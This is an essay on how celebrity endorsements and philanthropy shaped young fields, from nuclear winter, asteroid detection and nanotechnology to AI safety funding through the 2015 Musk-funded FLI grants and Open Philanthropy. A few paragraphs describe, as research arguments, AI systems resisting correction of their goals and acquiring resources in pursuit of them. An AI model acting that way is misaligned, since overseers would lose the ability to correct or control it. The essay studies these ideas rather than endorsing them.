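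A bigger problem was probably that Sagan presented a preliminary result and a political programme together. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported applause from disarmament enthusiasts at the Washington conference. The head of the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals was delighted to have a study that "cannot be written off as the rhetoric of antinuke activists". But the activists' enthusiasm made the study easier to dismiss. In 1985, Reason's *Nuclear Winter* called Sagan the "prophet of doom" of a publicity campaign for disarmament. Anyone who thought Sagan would welcome any argument against nuclear weapons could discount his support for this one, as Karnofsky discounted Thiel's money.

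Sagan's opponents also had political views. According to Shortform, the physicists Edward Teller, Frederick Seitz and Robert Jastrow were unhappy with both the direction of the research and Sagan himself. Martin (1988) concluded in *Nuclear winter* that political interests seemed to have influenced how much attention scientists gave the theory, some of the assumptions in the models, and the criticisms. Some scientists with no obvious stake were also irritated. In 1986 the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote about the research in *Nature* under the title "Towards a scientific exercise", which implies that the research had not yet been scientific.

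The damage to the claim looks modest. The scientists the Pentagon paid to examine it found it plausible, and others tested it on better models, which is about as much as anyone proposing a new theory can hope for. The lower estimates hurt Sagan more than they would have hurt an obscure modeller, because he had presented the frightening version to 10 million households and a routine correction could look like a retreat.

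World politics did more harm to the research than Sagan's critics did. Badash (2009), in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, traces the rise and fall of the science through the politics of the Reagan years. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of a recent report on the subject, describes a collapse of interest and funding after the Cold War ended in 1991 and a revival from 2007. The physical effects of smoke had not changed by 1991, but people had become less worried about nuclear war.

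### A telescope without a donor

Unlike Sagan, who wanted attention for a finding, the B612 Foundation wanted money to build a space telescope. In 2012 the Californian charity, led by the former astronauts Rusty Schweickart and Ed Lu, announced Sentinel, an infrared telescope that would find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across. Congress had told NASA in 2005 to find the same share by 2020, but had provided no money to do it.

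B612 planned to raise Sentinel's estimated $450 million cost privately, and needed $30 million to $40 million a year. It raised about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013, according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. At the 2013 rate, Sentinel would have taken around 280 years to fund, even if B612 had no other expenses. Its expenses that year were more than $1.5 million.

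NASA had agreed to give B612 the use of its deep-space antennas and other help, but no cash. The help was worth roughly $30 million in total, according to Scientific American, and depended on B612 keeping to a schedule that ended with a launch in December 2016. B612 missed every milestone, and NASA ended the agreement in August 2015. By then NASA had spent about $200,000 and 500 hours of staff time, a NASA spokesman told SpaceNews. Two years later Lu told SpaceNews that B612 was turning to much smaller satellites, and that he was fairly confident other telescopes would find the larger asteroids.

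The foundation had many well-known allies. In December 2014 Lu and Schweickart helped launch Asteroid Day, an annual awareness campaign, with Bill Nye, a television science presenter and head of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The other speakers at the London launch included Brian May, the guitarist of Queen, and Martin Rees, who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk two years before (*Asteroid Day announced in London and San Francisco*, 2014). Rees read out a declaration calling for a hundredfold increase in the rate of asteroid discovery. More than 100 people signed it, including Richard Dawkins, the singer Peter Gabriel, the investor Steve Jurvetson and at least 38 astronauts and cosmonauts, according to The Planetary Society's *ASTEROID DAY A GLOBAL DAY OF AWARENESS IS SLATED FOR JUNE 30*.

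Sentinel's failure is not a clean test of these endorsements, because the declaration was about finding asteroids in general and came when Sentinel was already well behind schedule. Still, astronauts had led B612 from the start, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Mapping Killer Asteroids* lists leaders of Silicon Valley companies and Google's charitable arm among the donors B612 approached. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. This was strong publicity for B612's cause, but its income that year was only $400,000 higher than the year before.

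Sentinel was hard to fund partly because a space telescope can't find asteroids until it is fully paid for, whereas a museum with half its money can open one wing. A donor considering a gift of $1 million had to believe that others would supply the remaining $449 million, and no lead donor gave enough to make that believable. Rich people may also have felt that taxpayers should fund a job Congress had given to NASA.

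### Why NASA's budget grew

NASA kept increasing its spending on asteroids over the same years. The table's figures, in millions of dollars, come from Dreier (2019), *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*.

| Fiscal year | NASA requested | NASA received | Other reasons to fund the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | None of note |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | A plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
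| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | The same plan |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | A plan to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit |
| 2017 | 50 | 60 | Work for a laboratory in Maryland |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | The same laboratory's spacecraft, at $98 million |

Dreier points out that the case for looking for asteroids was no better in 2010 than in 2005, but NASA's human spaceflight programme now needed them. A review in 2009 had found the existing plan to return to the Moon unsustainable and suggested an asteroid as an intermediate destination. A few months later, NASA asked for five times as much money for asteroid searches. It doubled the request for 2014, when it wanted to capture a small asteroid and first had to find a suitable one. A 2010 report by the National Research Council gave the increases a scientific basis, but NASA's budget documents also repeatedly cited the plans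 for astronauts.

The next jump came with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft that NASA deliberately crashed into an asteroid in 2022, changing its orbit. Congress started paying for DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier thinks Congress did this because the Johns Hopkins laboratory in Maryland that managed DART was about to run out of planetary missions.

SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* agrees that the plans for astronauts brought in money, but credits the Chelyabinsk explosion with galvanising interest in the threat. This is compatible with the account above if interest can grow without bringing in money. The White House had settled its 2014 request before the meteor arrived, so the explosion cannot explain that increase. More generally, close approaches and impacts have tended to produce new laws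 and studies but not larger budgets. Dreier works for the Planetary Society, an advocacy group headed by a celebrity, so he had no obvious motive to play down publicity.

Asteroid detection did need people inside NASA and Congress who cared about it and saw how it could serve other ends. The Near-Earth Object Camera, a NASA-backed rival to Sentinel, entered the competition for science missions several times. That was the natural place for it, but it never won because its main purpose was protecting people rather than answering scientific questions. The Future of Humanity Institute had the same problem with academic funders. The camera project moved ahead, under the name NEO Surveyor, only after NASA gave planetary defence its own budget.

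The promise of Sentinel may have delayed its rival telescope by crowding out public money. Some scientists worried in 2015 that NASA would see no need to pay for a telescope that a charity had promised to provide. The planetary scientist Timothy Swindle told Scientific American that if Sentinel could not fly, "then it's just a distraction from getting a job done that needs to get ..." NASA said that year that it was re-examining its reliance on the private sector for a space survey. However, nobody has shown that NASA would have funded the other telescope sooner without Sentinel.

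The public money did produce results. Astronomers had found 24% of the estimated asteroids 140 metres or larger by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). That is still half of what Congress wanted by 2020. NEO Surveyor will cost about $1.6 billion, more than three times the estimate for Sentinel, which suggests that B612 might have run short even if it had reached its fundraising target. David, a space journalist, reports that NEO Surveyor will launch no earlier than September 2027.

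Public support has not made NASA's asteroid detection programme secure. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. In May 2025 the office in charge of this work had one full-time civil servant and a contractor to help.

### Drexler's machines and the chemists

Molecular nanotechnology has fared much worse than either of the other fields. Its central idea is the assembler, a microscopic machine that would bond atoms so precisely that it could build almost anything physically possible. Drexler and a small group of supporters have promoted the idea since the mid-1980s. They have attracted plenty of media coverage but little scientific interest or funding.

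Molecular assemblers also attracted at least one eminent believer. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* warning that self-replicating assemblers, along with robotics and genetic engineering, could endanger humanity. Many readers must have first learned about assemblers from Joy's essay. But he was a computer scientist, and chemists had no special reason to accept his judgement of what was chemically possible. His support was also awkward, because it is hard for officials to fund a technology that might destroy the world.

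The United States set up a National Nanotechnology Initiative in the early 2000s. Drexler had done more than anyone to make the subject famous, but he had almost no part in the initiative. The money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which is what most scientists now mean by nanotechnology. In effect, Drexler's publicity helped make the name "nanotechnology" valuable, and other researchers benefited.

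In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, a 2017 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation Karnofsky led, Luke Muehlhauser tried to work out what had gone wrong with molecular nanotechnology. He chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in 2016. He grouped molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Cryonics began in the 1960s and had preserved only about 250 people by the time he wrote.

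Muehlhauser found that advocates in both fields wrote for a popular audience before they had done much technical work. Journalists loved the subject. Scientists in neighboring fields (chemists in one case and cryobiologists, who study life at low temperatures, in the other) were annoyed that ideas with little evidence got more attention than their own research. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the attention had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made matters worse by being dismissive of these scientists, the people they most needed to recruit.

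The scientists responded with boundary work, which went remarkably far in cryonics. Cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds, until the cryonicists threatened to sue. They changed the bylaws of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out, denied promotion within the societies to colleagues with links to cryonics, and asked some to resign. They threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. They also asked California's regulator of funeral directors to investigate cryonicists and shut them down. These details come from a cryonicist's history of the dispute, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased.

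Muehlhauser also suggests a simpler reason why the two fields stayed small, which is that their central claims may be wrong, or at least too doubtful to justify much investment. In that case, better manners would have changed very little. He says he is very uncertain whether the early publicity had much effect, and he spent much less time on these cases than on some others.

Nuclear winter helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Sagan's team also went to the public early and annoyed people. But climate scientists could test the claim by adding smoke to their own models, and many did so instead of shutting the team out. Chemists had no comparable way to test an assembler. Early publicity may do most damage when outsiders cannot test the claim, because they can then judge only the people making it. This is only one comparison, and TTAPS also had the advantage that its authors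 were established scientists at places like NASA and Cornell.

### What quieter money achieved

Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely, and donors to that field got a lot for their money. He estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early money to the Hastings Center, the first major institute. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote two of the most influential documents in the field, the *Belmont Report* and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

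None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey about teaching ethics required a course in it. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Students learned from textbooks by bioethicists, because doctors had not written any. Muehlhauser thinks the early funders probably played a major part in this change and that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without them, though he admits it is hard to be sure. People still argue about whether the change was good for medicine.

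The funders paid for fairly ordinary things such as institutes, workshops and visiting scholars. Their main advantage was that no established group was defending its authority over medical ethics. Heart transplants and research scandals had raised urgent ethical questions, which the American Medical Association had left to the conscience of individual doctors. Judges and government commissions needed experts, and bioethicists were available. The historian Robert Baker, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, argues that European medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. Bioethicists there remained second-tier figures, and Dutch doctors negotiated the practice of euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

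Money also worked well in law and economics, which uses economics to study legal rules. Conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989 to build up the subject, much of it at elite law schools, and other schools felt they had to keep up. Henry Manne, its most energetic organiser, ran economics courses for judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. These programmes looked like normal academic activity to the people they were meant to persuade, and any law professor could judge the work for herself.

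The same donors did badly with their first conservative law firms, which depended on local businessmen who tended to abandon their free-market principles when government intervention helped their own companies. A critical 1980 report for one of the foundations recommended relying less on business money and focusing more on universities, and the donors largely took the advice. Muehlhauser also suspects that free-market economics succeeded after the 1930s mainly because it flattered and enriched the people who could pay to promote it. Environmentalists had no such patrons for many of their campaigns but still built a powerful movement on many small gifts.

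### Predictions for AI safety

If AI safety resembles nuclear winter, a famous scientist can get the public's attention within days and help bring about hearings and modest research budgets within a year or two. Binding policy should be much slower, because officials can always say that the estimates are too uncertain. Any specific forecast that a celebrity makes famous will also become a liability once researchers revise it, even if the danger remains serious. But public interest in AI safety has a better chance of lasting, because AI keeps getting more capable, whereas nuclear winter lost its urgency when the Soviet Union collapsed.

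The asteroid case suggests that famous signatures will not raise enough money for anything very expensive. Large sums will probably come when AI safety work helps a powerful institution do something it already wants to do, as a company might pay for research that makes its products more reliable. The work will then tend to follow the institution's needs, just as NASA's asteroid budget followed its plans for astronauts. But AI safety in 2014 needed far less than the $450 million B612 sought for its telescope. It could use a few hundred thousand dollars at a time, and every gift paid for some research whether or not another followed, so a single convinced donor could make a difference that B612's hundreds of prospects could not. A donor who publicly promises to take care of the problem and then fails to deliver could do harm if other funders stay away in the meantime.

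Drexler's experience suggests a gloomier outcome. By 2014 AI safety already had popular books, summits and a magazine cover, but little technical work. Its advocates were telling AI researchers that their life's work might be catastrophic, which is hard to say without giving offence. On Muehlhauser's account, those researchers could be expected to resent more warnings from famous people and to try to keep AI safety out of their conferences, especially if the warnings came from people outside computer science. They could be expected to respond better to funding for technical research that they could judge by their own standards.

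Nanotechnology and cryonics may instead have stayed small because their science was weak. If so, AI researchers would become more receptive to safety work as AI systems improved and the dangers became easier to study, even if the early publicity had been tactless. Because AI did improve quickly after 2014, a rise in AI safety's standing among researchers could hide some harm from the endorsements.

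The history of bioethics suggests that a few million dollars can have a large effect if the established profession is neglecting a question that officials will soon need answered. AI researchers mostly neglected safety before 2014, which gave donors an opening. But the leaders of the researchers' main scientific society had already urged colleagues not to leave the ethics of AI to others. If enough of them had listened, donors' money might have produced a result closer to Europe's, with AI safety specialists in a minor advisory role while AI researchers made the decisions.

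## Hawking, Musk and the 2015 grants programme

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in a British newspaper that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. By January 2015 the entrepreneur Elon Musk had promised $10 million for research on the problem. AI safety now had the support of a famous scientist, as nuclear winter had, and of the kind of donor that B612 never found. But AI researchers were involved from the beginning, so it is unclear how much the famous names added.

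### The warnings of 2014

Hawking wrote *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent, with the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They argued that no law of physics stops machines from out-thinking brains, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. AI's effects, they wrote, would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it at all. They also complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on these issues outside the non-profit institutes CSER, FHI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

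FLI was a new organisation in Boston, with Tegmark as president and Jaan Tallinn among its founders. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell also sat on CSER's advisory board, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014). The newspaper's author notes listed their posts and prizes but not these connections. Hawking was drawing attention to an institute he already advised, but many readers must have taken him for an outsider who had noticed the danger by himself.

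In *Superintelligence*, published that summer, Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals could be catastrophic, and that people should work out how to control one before building it. At the beginning of August, Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Users shared or liked the message thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. Within days, Tech Times and Business Insider pointed out how few research centres studied the subject and named FHI and CSER, as CSER noted in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014). The timing makes it very likely that the tweet prompted this coverage.

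Musk went further in October. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reported that he wanted governments to start regulating AI, and that he thought HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, so the warning was probably not part of a planned campaign. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern, and the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) lists him and Musk as endorsers of Bostrom's book.

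The warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates were not independent, so agreement among three such different men is weaker evidence than it may seem. Musk and Gates both endorsed the same book, and Hawking and Musk both advised CSER and FLI.

### Objections to the celebrities

In Skeptic's *Beware the Dystopian Visions of Celebrity Scientists* (2014), the science writer Mike McRae accused Hawking of "expert-creep", the habit of scientists celebrated in one discipline making public statements about another. AI researchers had to justify their work to the public and already faced tired questions about the *Terminator* films. Few of them had anything like Hawking's fame to help them answer him.

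McRae's complaint about fame is fair, since Hawking's knowledge of black holes gave him a huge audience for his views on computer science but no special insight into it. The complaint is weaker against the May article, because Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook. McRae also misread the argument, taking Hawking to be predicting that a machine would somehow wake up and turn malevolent.

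Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, answered this mistake with an argument of Russell's in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. Human values are very hard to define, so the goals people give an AI system may not match them. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. A system pursuing the wrong goal could therefore destroy humanity as a side effect, even if it had no ill will towards anyone.

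Other critics thought the worry was premature. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Muehlhauser had already replied to this kind of objection in his article. He and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, but they thought making it safe would take decades of research, so it made sense to begin early. This answers the objection only if researchers can do useful work before they know what the machines will look like, which many of them doubted.

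Muehlhauser also cited a survey of the world's most-cited AI scientists. On average, they put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8% if someone built human-level AI, and the probability of an outcome that was "on balance good" at 40%. Neither side could claim their support, because they were much less pessimistic than Hawking but still gave catastrophe a probability far too high to dismiss.

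### The conference and the letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with 79 participants. Tallinn paid for it. Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They included the three founders of DeepMind and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Two others, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had chaired the 2008 panel that mostly doubted an intelligence explosion would happen.

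Most of the programme covered subjects that any AI researcher could discuss without embarrassment, such as jobs and legal liability for self-driving cars. The last session on the Sunday, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about superintelligence, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk. FLI kept journalists out, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. Unlike Sagan, who had gone to magazines before journals, FLI let the experts argue in private first.

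Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) drafted an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", along with a longer document on research priorities. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published both a week after the conference. FHI soon reported more than 5,000 signatories to the letter, and FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives 8,600. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

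The letter was easy to sign, since few engineers oppose robust and beneficial products and signers did not have to believe in an intelligence explosion. A signature was therefore weak evidence that a researcher feared superintelligence. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, signed although he thought one-sided media attention to the risks was impugning his field. In February, Bloomberg asked in a headline whether Musk was right about AI and answered, "Researchers Don't Think So".

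The letter's mild wording still made the subject more respectable, because a researcher who was privately worried could now raise it with colleagues by pointing to a letter that many of them had signed. Nate Soares of MIRI later called the conference a turning point, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. In *2015 a year in review*, FLI claims that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety beforehand. Soares attended the conference and FLI hosted it, so both had reason to think it important, but judging by the list of signatories, the subject's standing probably did improve somewhat.

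### Who persuaded whom

FLI announced Musk's gift on 15 January, three days after the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", Musk said in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) republished in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. He said he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. Taken at face value, this means the researchers' views prompted his donation.

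The letter can't fully explain the gift. Musk had been warning about AI since August at the latest, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers when it welcomed the gift. The letter might have changed what he did about his fears. In October he had wanted regulation, but in January he paid for research, which is a much more natural response to a few thousand scientists asking for it. Crediting the letter was also tactful, since some AI researchers resented his warnings and many might now apply for his money.

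Hawking and Musk had some influence on the scientists too. Francesca Rossi, who signed the letter and was president of the main international AI conference, thought it very important that everybody know AI researchers were seriously considering these concerns. This would have been less urgent if Hawking and Musk had not put the concerns in the newspapers. Some participants may also have attended the Puerto Rico conference partly to meet Musk. But Tallinn paid for that conference, scientists organised it, and Russell, Tegmark and Dewey wrote the letter, so something very similar would probably have happened even if Musk had never heard of Bostrom.

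The grants were different because nobody else was offering to spend $10 million on AI safety research in January 2015, and the field's existing donors had been giving much smaller amounts. Most likely, Bostrom's book and the people around it made Musk more worried, the conference and letter showed him that respected scientists wanted to work on the problem, and his money then attracted researchers whom his tweets would have annoyed.

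### How the programme worked

FLI offered $6 million of Musk's gift in the first round. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, even though FLI's *AI grant results* (2015) described the notice as short and the topic as unusual. Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. A panel made the final choices in late June, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July, less than six months after the gift.

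About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the winners received about 7% of the money all applicants had requested. FLI has variously given the total awarded as $7.1 million, about $7 million and, in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. The 37 amounts in its annual report add up to $6.7 million, or about $2.2 million a year over three years. Around 2010, the field's two main institutes had a combined budget of less than $1 million a year, part of which went to other subjects.

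The largest grant, $1.5 million, funded a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre under Bostrom. The other 36 ranged from $20,000 to $342,727 and covered a wide range of work. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 to make AI systems explain their decisions to people. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received the same amount to study how a system could detect situations its designers had not anticipated. Heather Roff's project was about keeping weapons under meaningful human control.

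A few projects dealt directly with machines smarter than people. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000, partly to build simple mathematical models of an AI system that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. This is difficult because a system is more likely to achieve its present goal if it stops anyone from changing it. Paul Christiano received $50,000 to study systems that would predict what a human supervisor would do and then do it, without asking each time. Such a system could work as fast as an autonomous one and stay under something like human control, if its predictions were good.

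Established AI researchers took the money happily. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Dietterich, Veloso and Rossi, all current or former heads of major AI bodies, praising the programme or their own projects. Given the chemists' treatment of Drexler and the cryobiologists' bylaws, one might have expected a boycott. AI researchers may have responded differently because FLI paid for work they could judge by their own standards and let their peers choose it.

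That arrangement made the programme less independent. Russell and Rossi, who sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, received the two largest grants after Bostrom's. Thirteen of the 37 lead investigators also appear in the Puerto Rico group photograph, and together they received almost exactly half the money, mostly because of the grant to Bostrom's centre. None of this shows favouritism. Russell and Rossi were among the most eminent applicants, and in a field this small, the best-qualified people were bound to know the organisers. But a sceptic could reasonably say that much of the gift went to people who had helped make the case for it.

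### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's organisation, contributed $1,186,000. It had followed the programme since Musk's announcement. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, read applications and joined the review panel. By about May its staff thought $6 million would leave some promising proposals without funding, so they told FLI to expect at least $1 million more.

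Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for contributing. The first was that its money would fund more research. Musk had capped his contribution to the round, so the programme was very unlikely to pay for the remaining proposals without more money. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects could have found funding elsewhere, but was far from sure that most could. The second reason was to help build the field. This was the first formal call for mainstream academic research on AI safety, and talented applicants who were turned away might lose interest in the subject for good.

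FLI also had to spend Musk's money in equal parts over three years. Some projects lasted only one or two years, so the programme could not have used its whole budget. The new money paid for short projects, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped to extend others.

Musk's $6 million thus attracted about 20 cents from Open Philanthropy for each dollar. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and might well have spent the same money on another AI safety project, so this may not have been crowding in. Musk's name probably didn't persuade it either, because it read the proposals itself and helped to choose among them. In the TechnoServe experiment, by contrast, the people who relied on the Gates Foundation's judgement knew little about the charity. Musk's gift produced 300 proposals for Open Philanthropy to read, and FLI had also impressed the staff it sent to Puerto Rico.

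Open Philanthropy had some complaints. FLI wanted its money as well as its advice, and FLI's early estimate of the number of excellent proposals turned out to be too high. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the money was no longer worth the paperwork. Open Philanthropy suspected that these withdrawals helped explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

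### What the grants achieved

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the most useful assessment, though Open Philanthropy was partly assessing its own work and admits that it had not studied the projects in depth. It thought that four of the 37 grants were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people or organisations in effective altruism who might well have done similar work anyway, and some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too.

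On these figures, between a quarter and a third of the projects were both good and plausibly due to the programme, which is a respectable result for a first attempt on a rushed timetable. The projects near the cut-off also did well. About eight would have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy's contribution, and six of them were going fairly well after a year.

The main new worry was that researchers would describe their existing work as AI safety and carry on as before. Money makes this tempting, and the open letter's broad language made it easy. The small budgets may have made the problem worse, since a laboratory is unlikely to change direction for so little money. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student.

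Later grants show that several of the people involved stayed in the field:

| 2015 grantee | Grant in 2015 | Later support or activity |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | $342,727 | $5.6 million to launch a centre for AI safety research |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | $225,000 from FLI for research on making powerful AI safe |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000 | $100,000 from FLI for research on value alignment |
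| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | $88,050 | Ran a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 | Further money for the centre from Open Philanthropy |

This sample consists mostly of people whom funders chose to support again, so we can't tell from it what share of the 37 stayed. It does suggest that the programme was better at keeping people than at recruiting them. Russell had been speaking at FHI conferences since 2013, Evans and Steinhardt were both in Puerto Rico, and Salamon's centre was part of the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy's later grant to Russell was sixteen times as large as FLI's and probably did more for his career in AI safety.

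Ermon is the most encouraging case. His 2015 project was about probabilistic inference, an ordinary topic in computer science. By the later round, which the Future of Life Institute describes as funding work on AI that does "what we want", he was studying how machines could infer people's goals from their behaviour. The funders wanted this kind of move towards AI safety, although two project titles are too little evidence to tell how much his research changed.

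The programme may have affected the people who ran it just as much. Dewey, who administered the grants, went on to lead Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy says, with little confidence, that the experience might have deepened Amodei's interest in safety. Musk helped found OpenAI before the end of 2015.

A programme director at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell, a computer scientist rather than a celebrity, then pressed for language similar to FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Such language fell far short of the regulation Musk had wanted, but it could bring in public money for years.

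### Press coverage and the public

Newspapers had been writing more about AI for years before Hawking and Musk took it up. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, examined more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to the middle of 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three people to rate each one on how relevant it was to AI, how optimistic it was, and whether it expressed particular hopes and fears, such as better healthcare or a loss of human control.

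The share of articles about AI began to rise sharply in late 2009, almost five years before Musk's tweet. Fast and Horvitz do not claim to know why, but they note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind deep learning, and a front-page story about the 2008 panel that Horvitz had chaired. Comparing coverage in 2013 and 2015 would therefore credit the celebrities with a trend that was already well under way.

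Fear of losing control was more than three times as common in recent articles about AI as in the 1980s. AI articles had also become more common, so the number of articles expressing this fear must have grown even faster. But the raters found only 231 mentions of it in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of stories about Musk and Hawking could noticeably change the figure for 2014 or 2015. Fast and Horvitz also counted a fear if even one of the three raters saw it, and when they checked this method on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

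They found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, so the rise is less likely to reflect only the tastes of one newspaper's editors. Neither dataset can show how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from progress in AI. One 2015 article that they quote discusses the worries of "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" by name, so some of the coverage was clearly about the two men's warnings.

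Famous names certainly helped get research into the news. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, a *Fortune* report on the grants, Vanian (2015) began by asking what Hawking, Gates and Musk had in common. Most of the article then covered projects on who should get the ticket when a robot runs a red light and how a computer could explain its stock trades. Few business magazines would have covered such projects without a billionaire's name in the headline.

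FLI counted more than 1,000 articles about itself and its members in 2015, a large number for an organisation run almost entirely by volunteers. But the warnings did not turn the press against AI. In the *New York Times*, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over thirty years, and optimistic coverage grew along with the fears after 2009.

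## Open Philanthropy as the main funder

Musk's $10 million attracted far more attention in 2015 than the $1.2 million Open Philanthropy added to his grants programme. But Open Philanthropy kept giving, and by 2026 it was committing $10 million about every four days. Most of the money came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

### How the money reached AI safety

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and then of Asana, which makes project management software. In 2011 he and Tuna started a foundation, Good Ventures, and Tuna took charge of giving the money away. They worked with GiveWell, the charity evaluator Karnofsky helped run. The partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

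Open Philanthropy's staff compared causes by how many individuals they affected and how deeply, how much extra money would help, and how little other donors were giving. AI risk ranked very well on the last criterion in 2015 because hardly anyone was paying for work on it. Tuna and Moskovitz had also embraced effective altruism, although Tuna prefers to discuss its ideas rather than use the label. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she compares AI to nuclear energy, an industry she thinks the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents. She thinks more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and let the industry grow. By the same reasoning, a donor would want to make AI safe partly so that people can enjoy its benefits.

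Celebrities seem to have had little to do with Open Philanthropy's funding of AI safety. It made AI risk a priority two months after Musk announced his gift, but Karnofsky had already been arguing with the Singularity Institute about the subject for years.

In 2017 the couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that presented safety as its main purpose. OpenAI later became one of the companies whose systems worry AI safety researchers most, so it is hard to call the grant a success or a failure for the field.

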